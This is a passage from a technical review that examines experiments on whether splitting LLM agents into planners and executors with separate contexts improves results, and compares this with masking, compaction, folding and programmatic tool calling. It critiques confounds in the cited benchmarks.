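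The rule removes many apparent successes when applied to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies. Five of the studies compared their systems with both one run of a single model and several sampled runs. The multi-agent system beat the single run in 123 of these paired comparisons, but in 53 of those it did not beat repeated sampling. On average, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower than baselines with repeated sampling or a matched budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that the nine studies are not a random sample. Six are sceptical audits, and one supplies more than a third of the configurations. Most of the systems studied use debate or voting, so the average is a poor guide to planners with isolated executors.

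A controlled experiment in the same paper is more directly relevant to handoffs. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also privately saw two of six further criteria that together favoured the right one. A single call with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. Five agents with partial evidence who debated for three rounds chose correctly 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, and used 23,604 tokens. Every agent had mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6% of cases.

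The system contained the necessary information, but the agents did not pass it on. This is an extreme case of handoff loss, in a small model from 2024, and a planner that asks each executor for particular facts would probably do better than a free discussion. The context was also only 777 tokens long, so splitting it did not reduce pollution, and the handoffs lost information without any benefit.

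In the ledger test with 100 transactions, the single agent and the split system each generated about 10,000 tokens per ledger, but the single agent read two million tokens of input and the split system 200,000. The split system did better with far fewer tokens in total, so its lead counts as a gain on that measure. Voting over several complete single-agent runs would hardly have closed the gap, since none of the 100 runs ended with the right balance. At 20 transactions, the split system generated twice as many tokens as the single agent, 1,611 against 806, mostly because of the notes. Its 15-point lead in correct final balances could therefore come partly from the extra computation, and a fair comparison on generated tokens would let the single agent use the difference to check its work.

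## Experiments on whether isolation improves multi-step tool use

The ledger test varied the length of the context directly, but its agents had no planner and no search engine. Experiments with planners and tools usually change other things besides the contexts. A fair test of isolation would compare two versions of one agent that share the same model, tools, prompts, training and total computation, and differ only in the text each model call receives.

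For the bus-station question, both versions would divide the problem into sub-tasks and look for one fact at a time. In the isolated version, the search for the station would start in a fresh context, while in the shared version the planner and executor would both still have the documents about Nelvana and Toronto in context. Any difference in accuracy would have to come from those documents.

Equal total computation is the hardest condition to meet. The shared-context version reads more text for the same number of calls, so an experimenter can equalise calls, tokens or money, but seldom all three. Training is also hard to match. A model trained only on short contexts may do badly in long ones for that reason alone, so each version needs its own training run with the same questions and rewards. None of the experiments below meets every condition.

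### CoDA and its strongest baseline

Liu and colleagues tested *CoDA* on seven question sets, three single-hop and four multi-hop. Their main measure is *exact match*, the share of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. The strongest baseline was AutoRefine, the single-context agent that got the bus-station question wrong. *Search and Refine During Think* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced AutoRefine, reports mostly higher scores for it than Liu and colleagues do.

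| Question set | *CoDA* | AutoRefine, according to Liu and colleagues | AutoRefine, according to Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (single-hop) | 44.1% | 42.4% | 46.7% |
| TriviaQA (single-hop) | 60.8% | 58.7% | 62.0% |
| PopQA (single-hop) | 45.2% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| HotpotQA | 40.7% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 40.8% | 32.8% | 39.3% |
| MuSiQue | 18.7% | 16.9% | 15.7% |
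| Bamboogle | 36.8% | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Average, as published | 40.7% | 38.0% | 40.5% |

Going by the middle column, *CoDA* gained 4.3 points on the multi-hop sets and only 1.4 on the single-hop ones. That is what one would expect if accumulated documents did harm, because multi-hop questions need more searches. Going by the last column, *CoDA* was 1.8 points ahead on the multi-hop sets and 1.2 behind on the others, and its overall lead falls from 2.7 points to 0.2. (The plain average of *CoDA*'s seven scores is 41.0%, slightly above the published figure, which would make the lead 0.5.)

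Both groups used the same 3-billion-parameter base model, the same copy of Wikipedia, the same retrieval model and three passages per search. Liu and colleagues rescored PopQA after merging duplicate questions, but the two sets of AutoRefine scores differ least on PopQA. Perhaps two training runs of the same method produced different results. If so, one run per method is too few to establish a lead of two or three points. The comparison is more favorable to *CoDA* on F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers. *CoDA* averaged 0.500, against the 0.477 that Shi and colleagues reported for AutoRefine.

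The two systems also had different rewards. AutoRefine's reward was its F1 score, or 0.1 if its answer was entirely wrong but its summaries contained the right one. *CoDA*'s reward had a much wider range and included the bonus for good summaries whether or not the final answer was right. These differences matter, since removing the summary bonus lowered *CoDA*'s F1 by about five points. Liu and colleagues nevertheless use AutoRefine as "CoDA without hierarchy" in their ablation, with the same scores as in the main comparison. The ablation therefore repeats the main result and does not isolate the effect of the hierarchy, because the two systems differ in other ways too.

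### The same gain from a summary in one context

In a second comparison, which looks cleaner, Liu and colleagues added the planner-executor structure to the single-context agent Search-R1, and its average exact match rose from 31.2% to 37.5%. Shi and colleagues tested a much smaller change on an agent that also scored 31.2%. They had it write a short summary after each search, in the same context and with the documents left in place, and its score rose to 37.6% without any extra reward for good summaries.

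| Questions | Points gained from adding a hierarchy to Search-R1 | Points gained from adding summaries in one context |
|---|---|---|
| Three single-hop sets, average | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA | 9.1 | 7.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 1.0 | 9.4 |
| MuSiQue | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| Bamboogle | 21.1 | 20.0 |
| All seven, average | 6.3 | 6.4 |

The summaries removed nothing from the context, yet they produced the same pattern of large gains on multi-hop questions and small gains on the rest, so that pattern is poor evidence for isolation. Nearly half of the hierarchy's average gain comes from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions.

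Better searching is a likely explanation for the results in both columns. Shi and colleagues found that the summary step made their agent search and find useful documents more often. The full AutoRefine learned to make two or more searches on a typical multi-hop question, and over half of those searches returned a document containing the answer, compared with 30% to 40% for two earlier agents. A planner that has to delegate one sub-task at a time probably also leads a model to make several narrow searches instead of one broad one. Matching the number of searches, or giving both agents the same queries, would show how much of the benefit remains.

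Liu and colleagues also looked at 3,916 questions with three or four hops. On MuSiQue, *CoDA*'s lead over AutoRefine grew from 1.8 points overall to 4.6 on these longer questions (10.6% against 6.0%). On 2WikiMultiHopQA, its lead shrank from 8.0 points to 6.4. Both agents scored higher on the longer 2WikiMultiHopQA questions than they did overall, so the number of hops is evidently a rough guide to difficulty. Only the MuSiQue results fit the idea that isolation matters more as the number of hops grows.

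### When each search returns more text

The most persuasive result for isolation in the *CoDA* experiments comes from varying how much text each search returns. Liu and colleagues raised the number of passages from 3 to 30, or from about 600 tokens per search to about 6,000. AutoRefine's average F1 fell from 0.49 to 0.24, while *CoDA*'s stayed about the same. The two agents scored almost the same at three passages, so the gap at 30 had to do with the extra text.

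AutoRefine's unfamiliarity with long contexts may explain the result as much as pollution does. Shi and colleagues trained it with three passages per search. In their tests with one to seven passages, it led the other agents by 4 to 10 points, with the widest lead at five. With 30 passages per search, two searches leave 12,000 tokens of documents in its context, many times what it had learned to handle. A *CoDA* executor that searches once has half as many.

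*CoDA*'s executors coped with 6,000 tokens although they too had apparently been trained with three passages, which counts against this explanation. So an unfamiliar length is not always harmful. Keeping each context closer to the lengths used in training is a real advantage of the design, but a developer might get the same advantage by training the single-context agent on 30 passages. Until someone tries that, the experiment shows only that isolation protected these particular models against more text than they were used to, not that a single-context agent has to fail with that much text.

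### More attempts for the divided agent

*CodeDelegator* needs no training, so differences in training cannot affect the results. Fei and colleagues ran it with DeepSeek-V3.2 on MCPMark, a set of 127 tasks in which an agent reads and changes data through five services. They compared it with ReAct and CodeAct, the two agents from their pilot study.

| Service | *CodeDelegator* | CodeAct | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
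| Playwright (web browser) | 27.0% | 9.7% | 13.0% |
| Notion (shared notes) | 34.8% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| Filesystem | 49.2% | 39.0% | 35.0% |
| GitHub | 38.0% | 27.9% | 18.5% |
| PostgreSQL (database) | 41.7% | 36.2% | 52.4% |
| All | 38.4% | 26.4% | 25.8% |

The overall lead of 12 points is about 15 tasks. CodeAct is the fairer comparison because both systems write code, and *CodeDelegator* beat it on every service. *CodeDelegator*'s loss to ReAct on PostgreSQL probably has little to do with separating contexts. Fei and colleagues suggest that a loop of database commands can fail halfway and leave the data in an inconsistent state, which is less likely when an agent issues one command at a time, as ReAct does. CodeAct's result is consistent with this explanation, since it did worst of all on PostgreSQL.

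The agents had very different limits. ReAct and CodeAct could take at most 200 steps and make at most ten errors. The Delegator could send out Coders up to 100 times, and each Coder could write and run code for up to 20 rounds, or 2,000 in total. Few runs probably needed anywhere near that many, but an agent that can hand a failed sub-task to a new Coder has an advantage over one that must stop after its tenth error, regardless of what is in its context. A baseline with the same number of fresh starts would have controlled for this advantage.

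Results on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark from the pilot study, were closer. Fei and colleagues ran each task four times. The table gives the average success rate per run and, after the slash, the share of tasks an agent completed in all four runs.

| Model and domain | ReAct | CodeAct | *CodeDelegator* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, retail | 79.6% / 58.8% | 70.2% / 47.0% | 82.0% / 57.0% |
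| DeepSeek-V3.2, airline | 58.5% / 36.0% | 59.0% / 32.0% | 63.5% / 46.0% |
| GPT-5, retail | 78.7% / 58.8% | 75.0% / 57.1% | 80.9% / 60.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 57.0% / 42.0% | 56.5% / 40.0% | 62.0% / 42.0% |

*CodeDelegator* had the best average in all four settings, by two to five points, but on repeated success it was slightly behind ReAct in one setting and level with it in another. Fei and colleagues emphasise the DeepSeek airline results, where *CodeDelegator*'s score fell 17.5 points from average to repeated success, compared with 27 for CodeAct. In the other three settings, *CodeDelegator*'s score fell more than either baseline's. Isolation does not seem to have made the agent more consistent in general, and *CodeDelegator*'s ten-point lead over ReAct in the airline domain amounts to five tasks out of 50.

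The advantage also did not grow steadily with difficulty. On the airline tasks with DeepSeek, *CodeDelegator* beat CodeAct by 11.2 points on medium tasks (nine more successes in 80 runs) and by 3.9 points on hard ones (two more in 52 runs), while the two scored about the same on easy ones. If context pollution were the main obstacle, the hard tasks should have shown the largest gain, because they had the longest contexts.

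### Taking the systems apart

In an ablation, Fei and colleagues removed components from *CodeDelegator* one after another. Removing the structured messages and separate workspaces caused the 4.7-point fall on MCPMark described earlier. They then replaced the Delegator and Coders with a single coding agent that still tracked its sub-tasks and variables, and success fell to 27.9%, 10.5 points below the full system.

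Only the further 5.8 points, about seven tasks, come from separating the roles, and a different order of removal could divide the 10.5 points differently. In the last step, Fei and colleagues also merged the contexts, merged the roles and stopped handing failed work to a fresh Coder. They did not test a version in which a Delegator and Coders all read one shared history, which would have separated the effect of the contexts from that of the roles.

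*HyMem* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system, has a similar gap in its ablation. It combines a planner and executor in separate contexts with two further components. For difficult analysis, the planner can open an *isolated reasoning* session, which works through the problem in its own context and returns a conclusion with supporting facts. A memory component periodically rewrites the planner's history as short notes on goals, completed work and lessons about the tools. No component needs training.

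The tests used text-only questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general research tasks, and 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. The last three columns each cover 50 of the BrowseComp-Plus questions, grouped by difficulty.

| Model and agent | GAIA | BrowseComp-Plus | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4, ReAct | 56.6% | 56.6% | 94% | 62% | 14% |
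| DeepSeek-V4, HyMem | 66.7% | 61.3% | 90% | 64% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B, ReAct | 11.8% | 32.0% | 70% | 24% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B, HyMem | 33.0% | 25.3% | 48% | 24% | 4% |

With the stronger model, nearly all of the gain on BrowseComp-Plus came from hard questions, as one would expect if isolation helps on long tasks. The turn limits were also fairly even. ReAct had up to 100 turns, while HyMem's planner had 12, with up to ten executor turns for each sub-task. Wang and colleagues report that the two systems used comparable numbers of tokens and tool calls.

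With the weaker model, HyMem did worse than ReAct on BrowseComp-Plus, and almost all of the loss was on easy questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gains depend on how well a model can follow the control instructions and return reliable reports. The weaker model's large gain on GAIA is hard to interpret because DeepSeek-V4 handled all auxiliary language tasks in every agent. If those tasks included condensing search results, HyMem's planner was using the output of a much stronger model, while plain ReAct would gain little from such help.

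The ablation removed isolated reasoning and memory one at a time, keeping the planner and executor separate throughout. On BrowseComp-Plus with DeepSeek-V4, success fell from 63.0% to 58.0% without isolated reasoning and to 54.0% without memory. On GAIA with Qwen3-32B, removing either one lowered success from 32.0% to 13.4%.

These results are rather discouraging for simply separating the planner from the executor. Without its memory component, HyMem still had separate planner and executor contexts and isolated reasoning, but it scored slightly below ReAct's 56.6%. On GAIA, removing either the memory component or isolated reasoning brought HyMem back almost to ReAct's level. The five points gained from isolated reasoning are more encouraging for isolation, though removing that component also removes up to five extra sessions of thinking. Wang and colleagues could have separated the two effects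 by comparing isolated reasoning with a planner that did the same analysis in its own context, with the same number of steps.

### Shared memory with separate roles

*Decoupling Reasoning from Action* (Sompalle, 2026), a small workshop study, compared three agent designs built on GPT-4o. In the first, a single model call handled planning, execution and memory. In the second, a separate planner and executor shared a memory. The third completely separated the planner, the executor and the memory, with memory available on request. All three had the same tools and system prompts and worked on tasks from MCPBench, a tool-use benchmark, with 15 tasks per setting and 6 to 25 distractors.

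With the fewest distractors, the single-context design scored higher than the fully separated one on all five quality measures, each rated from 0 to 10. The gap was largest for correct tool parameters (8.08 against 7.12) and choice of tools (7.80 against 6.94). For planning, awareness of dependencies between steps, and grounding in evidence, it was at most 0.28, too small a difference to establish with 15 tasks. The design with shared memory did not score highest on any measure.

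Sompalle explains the result by suggesting that GPT-4o uses the raw record of its earlier steps as an informal chain of reasoning. This is plausible for parameters, because a single agent that has just read a customer number in a tool's output can copy it into the next call, whereas a separate executor has the number only if the planner passed it on. But the study did not test this explanation, for example by removing the record from the single agent.

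More distractors slowed all three designs down.

| Design | Time with 6 distractors | Time with 25 distractors | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single context | 71 s | 231 s | 3.24 times |
| Separate roles, shared memory | 108 s | 244 s | 2.26 times |
| Fully separated | 189 s | 260 s | 1.38 times |

Sompalle concludes in *Decoupling Reasoning from Action* that role-separated agents scale more stably. The ratios support this, but the separated design was still the slowest at 25 distractors. Its ratio is low partly because it started at 189 seconds. The single agent slowed by 160 seconds and the separated one by 71. If each had kept slowing at its average rate, they would have taken the same time at about 31 distractors, beyond the range of the test.

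All three designs completed every task, so the tasks were too easy to show whether isolation helps an agent succeed. The case for separation under heavy load also rests on time, but context pollution means worse decisions, so comparing the quality scores at 25 distractors would be more relevant. Sompalle calls sharing memory between separate roles an "anti-pattern", but the shared-memory design ranked between the other two on speed at every load, and was faster than full separation even under the heaviest.

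### Matched budgets on six kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested a single agent and four multi-agent designs with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. They kept the prompts and tools the same and tried to match the amount of computation. The design closest to a planner with executors has an orchestrator that assigns parts of a task to several subagents and combines their reports. The table shows scores averaged over the models.

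| Benchmark | Single agent | Orchestrator with subagents | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts in documents) | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
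| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

PlanCraft shows how splitting a task among agents can hurt performance. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid, and crafted the wall. With the task split, an orchestrator had one subagent research the recipe, another check the inventory, and a third craft the wall. Looking up the recipe takes one call and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two sub-tasks were pointless and used up a limited budget on messages.

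The financial questions divided much more naturally into separate tasks. One subagent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effects on the business, whereas the single agent worked through its sources one at a time and did not get far in any of them. The gain came more from this breadth than from the orchestrator, since a design in which subagents worked alone and a final step only joined their outputs still improved on the single agent by 57%.

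That design, which Kim and colleagues call "independent", also shows how little isolation can achieve alone. Its agents had separate contexts and did not communicate. It had the worst result of all the designs on PlanCraft, 70% below the single agent. Its average success rate over the six benchmarks was 37.0%, compared with 46.6% for the single agent and 46.3% for the orchestrator design.

Some evidence suggests that a planner helps an agent keep track of what it knows. Kim and colleagues found that agents failed to use something they had already established, such as a company's name, in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases at baseline and in 8.3% with an orchestrator. They attribute the lower rate to the orchestrator combining reports, but it could equally come from the shorter text the orchestrator had to read. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

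It is unclear how closely the budgets matched. Kim and colleagues state that all designs had the same total of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per attempt, but they also report 67.7 successes per thousand tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the orchestrator design. Since the two had nearly the same success rate, the orchestrator design must have used about three times as many tokens by that count. If so, its losses are more striking and its gain on the financial questions is less striking.

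The tasks were also short for a study of context pollution. The single agent took only about seven turns on average, so old material had little time to build up in its context, although tool outputs added to the 4,800 tokens. Two of the six benchmarks had 20 tasks for each combination, and an individual score there could be off by 20 points either way.

Kim and colleagues propose a practical rule that adding agents tends not to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The orchestrator design did do worse than the single agent on all three benchmarks above that threshold. Below it, the results were one large gain, one tie and one substantial loss, so a low single-agent score does not guarantee that a split will help. The statistical support for the rule is weaker than the paper suggests, because the regression term for a penalty on adding agents to tasks where a single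 agent already does well survives neither the correction for repeated testing nor the one for having only six benchmarks. The result that survives both corrections is that systems do better on those tasks.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents did better than a strong orchestrator with weak subagents in all three model families. This agrees with the results on financial documents described earlier, where upgrading the executor helped and upgrading the planner did not.

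### Current models

DeepSeek-V4 is the newest model in any of these experiments. Kim and colleagues checked their predictions against frontier models left out of the main analysis, and the predictions for multi-agent designs were off by 6.1 points on average. But they did this only on BrowseComp-Plus, where the orchestrator had made almost no difference. In the more recent customer deployments that Anthropic described in October 2026, a single agent often did better than specialist subagents, but those companies were improving their products and weren't trying to vary only the contexts.

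Testing isolation on GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5 would require longer tasks than most of those above. Current agents often finish work that takes a skilled person a day, so three Wikipedia passages or seven turns of tool use will hardly strain their contexts. For each experiment, the table lists the difference other than isolation that most limits its value as evidence.

| Experiment | Comparison | Result | Main confound |
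|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, main test | *CoDA* against AutoRefine, Qwen2.5-3B | 40.7% against 38.0% | Separate training with different rewards; AutoRefine's own paper reports 40.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, Search-R1 | With and without a hierarchy | 37.5% against 31.2% | More and narrower searches; summaries in one context gave the same gain |
| Liu and colleagues, 3 to 30 passages | *CoDA* against AutoRefine | F1 stable against a fall from 0.49 to 0.24 | AutoRefine trained on three passages per search |
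| Fei and colleagues, MCPMark | *CodeDelegator* against ReAct and CodeAct | 38.4% against 25.8% and 26.4% | Many more permitted steps, and fresh attempts after failure |
| Wang and colleagues, BrowseComp-Plus | HyMem against ReAct | 61.3% against 56.6% with DeepSeek-V4; 25.3% against 32.0% with Qwen3-32B | Added memory and reasoning components; no test without the planner-executor split |
| Sompalle, MCPBench | One context against full separation, GPT-4o | Higher quality and shorter times in one context; smaller slowdown with separation | 15 easy tasks per setting, all completed by every design |
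| Kim and colleagues, six benchmarks | Single agent against orchestrator with subagents | From +80.8% to −50.3% | Parallel work, and short runs with little text to isolate |

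## Other ways to keep a context clean

Most of the planner-executor systems described so far were tested against agents that keep everything they read, but few developers run agents that way. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Code trims old tool results and replaces its history with a summary when the window is nearly full, and that Codex and OpenCode also summarise at a set limit. A single agent that clears its own context is therefore a more relevant comparison. If it makes decisions as well as an isolated planner does, keeping the context clean is no reason to add a second role.

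In the earlier example, a software installation fails with a permission error until the agent finds a working setting. Suppose the instructions take up 1,000 tokens and the agent makes five attempts, each with 100 tokens of reasoning and commands and a 2,000-token log. The working setting is an option in the last command. The agent needs none of this for its next job, but it needs the setting later, when a second package fails.

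| Method | What remains of the installation | Tokens in the context | Is the setting still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | Five attempts with full logs | 11,500 | Yes, among 10,000 tokens of logs |
| Masking | Reasoning and commands, with a 10-token placeholder for each log | 1,550 | Yes, in the last command |
| Compaction | A 300-token summary | 1,300 | Only if the summary includes it |
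| Folding | A 100-token request and a 100-token report | 1,200 | Only if the report includes it |
| Logs in files | Reasoning and commands, with a file name and a 100-token extract for each log | 2,000 | Yes, and the full logs are available on request |
| Planner and executor | A 100-token sub-task and a 100-token result | 1,200 | Only if the result includes it |

Folding leaves the same text in the context as delegating to an executor does. Masking, the crudest method in the table, keeps the setting without anyone having to foresee that it would matter.

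### Masking old tool outputs

*Masking* replaces every tool output older than the last M turns with a short placeholder, but keeps the model's reasoning and tool calls. Deleting whole turns would also remove the calls, including the setting in the example. Masking needs no extra model call, and it removes most of the text, so the context still grows, but much more slowly. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) found that tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, a program that fixes software faults.

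The study compared masking with summarising on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Masking kept the last ten outputs. Summarising condensed 21 turns at a time and left the last ten turns unchanged. The table gives the share of tasks solved, with the average cost per task in brackets.

| Model | Nothing removed | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% ($1.12) | 15.0% ($0.55) | 16.0% ($0.50) |
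| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0% ($0.51) | 24.6% ($0.46) | 24.8% ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% ($1.29) | 54.8% ($0.61) | 53.8% ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% ($0.41) | 35.6% ($0.18) | 36.0% ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4% ($0.56) | 36.4% ($0.24) | 31.4% ($0.25) |

Masking was the cheapest option in four of the five rows. Its success rate was within about a point of the summaries' in the first four rows and five points higher in the last. Summaries cost more partly because each one takes an extra model call and partly because agents with summaries often worked for longer. Gemini without reasoning averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop.

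The savings are clear, but it is unclear whether removing old text improves the agent's decisions. Lindenbauer and colleagues write that neither method significantly reduced the solve rate, but their table marks both declines in the last row as significant. In the other rows, removing old text changed the solve rate by between −2.0 and +3.2 points. If the old logs had been doing much harm, removing them should have raised the solve rate more.

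It is also easy to choose the wrong size for a fixed window. In OpenHands, another coding agent, a window of ten turns sharply reduced success, and masking matched summaries only with a window of 58 turns. On a sample of 50 tasks, the cheapest arrangement masked outputs from the start and summarised only when a run grew very long. It cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone.

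### Compaction

*Compaction* replaces an agent's earlier context with a summary, and the same agent continues from it. In the version that Li, Hou and colleagues train in *CompactionRL* (2026), when fewer than 10,240 tokens of space remain, the program prompts the model to write down the goal, the completed work, any unresolved errors and the likely next steps. The program then builds a new context from the standing instructions, the summary and the last two turns.

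In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a summary loses, using 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three. They stopped a successful run 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through and had one of twelve models compress the history to a tenth of its length. A fixed agent then had to finish the task from the summary, with files and other saved work as they stood at the cut, and with no more actions than the original run had left. It finished 68.5% of the tasks with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve models, and 56.7% on average across all twelve.

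Ordinary compaction probably loses less than this. Even with the full history, a fresh attempt might have needed a few more actions than the limit allowed, so the summary may not have caused every failure. Cutting a history to a tenth of its length is also severe, since the coding histories averaged only 2,300 tokens at the earliest cut, which left about 230 for the summary.

The more useful result is that the loss depends on the kind of task. Chen and colleagues also had the agent continue some coding tasks with the edited files but no summary or history.

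| Point of the cut | Web search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

A coding agent's progress is mostly in its files, which a summary can't damage. At the earliest cut, the summary did not help. A search agent's evidence exists only in its context, so a later cut puts more of it at risk. Agents were more likely to repeat finished work when a summary left out something critical, and runs were more likely to end early when a summary presented a guess as settled.

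Summaries are hard to write because nobody knows what the agent will need later. In one case from *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), an agent looking for a first name had three candidates, Tom, Declan and Brian, and had partly confirmed Tom. The summary listed only Declan and Brian as awaiting verification, but the answer was Tom. Omissions like this made up roughly 90% of the compaction failures in the study. *Slipstream* lets the agent continue in the old context while a separate call writes the summary, then checks the summary against the steps the agent took in the meantime. This raised success by 1.3 to 8.8 points over ordinary compaction. Running the two in parallel without the check saved time but hardly changed accuracy.

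Training a model to write better summaries also helps. When Li and colleagues changed only the model that wrote the summaries, GLM-4.7-Flash's success on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. *FoldAct* (2025) argues against training summaries like ordinary actions because a summary determines what the model reads at every later step. *CompactionRL* rewards both summaries and actions for the final outcome, correcting for their different lengths and positions in the run. The larger GLM-4.5-Air solved 59.8% of the tasks with compaction but no such training, 64.5% when training covered only its actions, and 66.4% when it also covered the summaries. The same model solved 64.0% when trained and run without compaction in a context of 160,000 tokens. The compacting agent held at most 80,000 tokens at once, though it could fill that space up to four times.

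These experiments also partly address Liu and colleagues' objection that an agent trained on full histories will cope badly with shortened ones. Turning on compaction for models trained without it lowered the smaller model's success rate from 52.5% to 48.2% but raised the larger model's from 58.3% to 62.5%.

### Folding a finished sub-task

*Folding* shortens the context when a sub-task ends, whereas compaction normally does so when space runs out. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives the model two extra tools. The model calls "branch" with instructions for a sub-task, works on it, and then calls "return" with a short report. The program removes everything between the two calls and keeps the report. The agent plans in the main thread, does its heavy tool work in branches, and cannot open a branch inside another.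 On one research question, folding four branches reduced 107,000 tokens to 6,000.

Sun and colleagues compared folding with summarising and with a single long context, using the same 36-billion-parameter model for all three. The folding and summarising agents had a 32,000-token context that they could fill about ten times. The researchers tested the agents on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions and the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

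| Agent | Context limit | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single context, untrained | 327,000 | 47.8% | 55.2% |
| Summaries, untrained | 32,000 | 38.6% | 48.8% |
| Folding, untrained | 32,000 | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Single context, GRPO | 327,000 | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summaries, GRPO | 32,000 | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding, GRPO | 32,000 | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, FoldGRPO | 32,000 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

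Sun and colleagues emphasise the last row, but FoldGRPO penalises the model for filling more than half of the main thread's space, for straying outside a branch's sub-task, and for failed tool calls. The summarising agent's training had no such penalties. When both were trained with the same GRPO, folding scored 4.0 points higher than summarising on the research questions, or about six questions, and 1.4 points higher on the coding tasks, a modest advantage for cutting at the end of a sub-task. Ordinary GRPO did not teach the model to keep its main thread short. On BrowseComp-Plus, the model opened slightly more branches after GRPO than before, yet its main thread grew from about 12,000 tokens to 22,000. After FoldGRPO, it was about 8,000.

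The model performed better with everything in one long context than with either of the shorter, cleaner contexts until it learned through training what to leave out.

### Keeping data outside the context

An agent can also avoid reading most of its tools' output. With *programmatic tool calling*, the model writes a script that calls the tools, and only the script's final output enters the context. For instance, a script can go through every page of a catalogue and return only the five products that are low in stock.

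Zeng, Huang and He (2026) tested this in *LOCA-bench* on 75 office tasks per setting. The relevant data for each task would take about 128,000 tokens to read.

| Model | No management | Clearing old tool results | Compaction | Programmatic tool calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.7% | 12.0% | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.3% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.7% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 49.3% |

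The comparison puts clearing and compaction at a disadvantage. For Gemini and GPT-5.2, both started only at 200,000 tokens. Without any context management, Gemini averaged 101,000 tokens per task and GPT-5.2 averaged 141,000, so many runs probably never reached the threshold. The gains from scripts are still large, and scripts also make it harder for a model to stop after the first page of results, which was a common failure.

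Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 34.0% to 49.3% with Anthropic's version of programmatic tool calling, but fell to 26.7% in Anthropic's agent framework, which offers subagents and compaction. Zeng and colleagues found that the model launched many subagents without giving them the tools they needed, then had to do the work itself in a context full of their failed attempts. This result reflects poor delegation by one older model, but it shows that isolation can add clutter to the main context.

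Scripts work when the agent knows what it is looking for. In other tasks, any detail may turn out to matter much later. A summary is likely to omit such a detail, and no division into sub-tasks can ensure that it will be in the context that needs it. StuLife, a benchmark that simulates a student's academic year, has 1,284 consecutive tasks. Of the 939 graded tasks, 207 depend on something the agent learned more than 50 tasks earlier.

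Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness as a Language*, built an agent for such tasks that acts by writing Python. When its context fills up, it starts a successor and gives it a summary, the next steps and the name of a variable containing the entire history. Giving the successor the variable's name instead of a copy of the text is called *passing by reference*. The successor can then search the history with code. All the agents in the comparison ran on GPT-5.4 nano.

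| Agent | Passed, long-range recall | Passed, all graded tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task in a fresh context, no memory | 24.8% | 52.5% | $4.40 |
| Subagents with copied text | 38.5% | 63.3% | $13.80 |
| Letta/MemGPT, a memory system with a search tool | 61.5–66.6% | 71.0–72.8% | $45–94 |
| History by reference | 72.5% | 74.1% | $15.60 |

In one exam question, the agent had to apply a fictional procedure from a lecture 291 tasks earlier. By then the history had gone through 65 handoffs in a typical run. The agent answered correctly in five of six runs by searching the history for the names of the procedures and finding the lectures. The subagents with copied text failed in all twelve of their runs. They had lost the lecture, and because each agent had to copy its instructions to the next, the instruction to look up old lectures had also faded or disappeared after several handoffs.

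The lead over copied text shows that a handoff can lose much less when the message points to the full record. Li and colleagues did not test compaction or masking on its own here, so the result does not show how well either would work.

### What a second role adds

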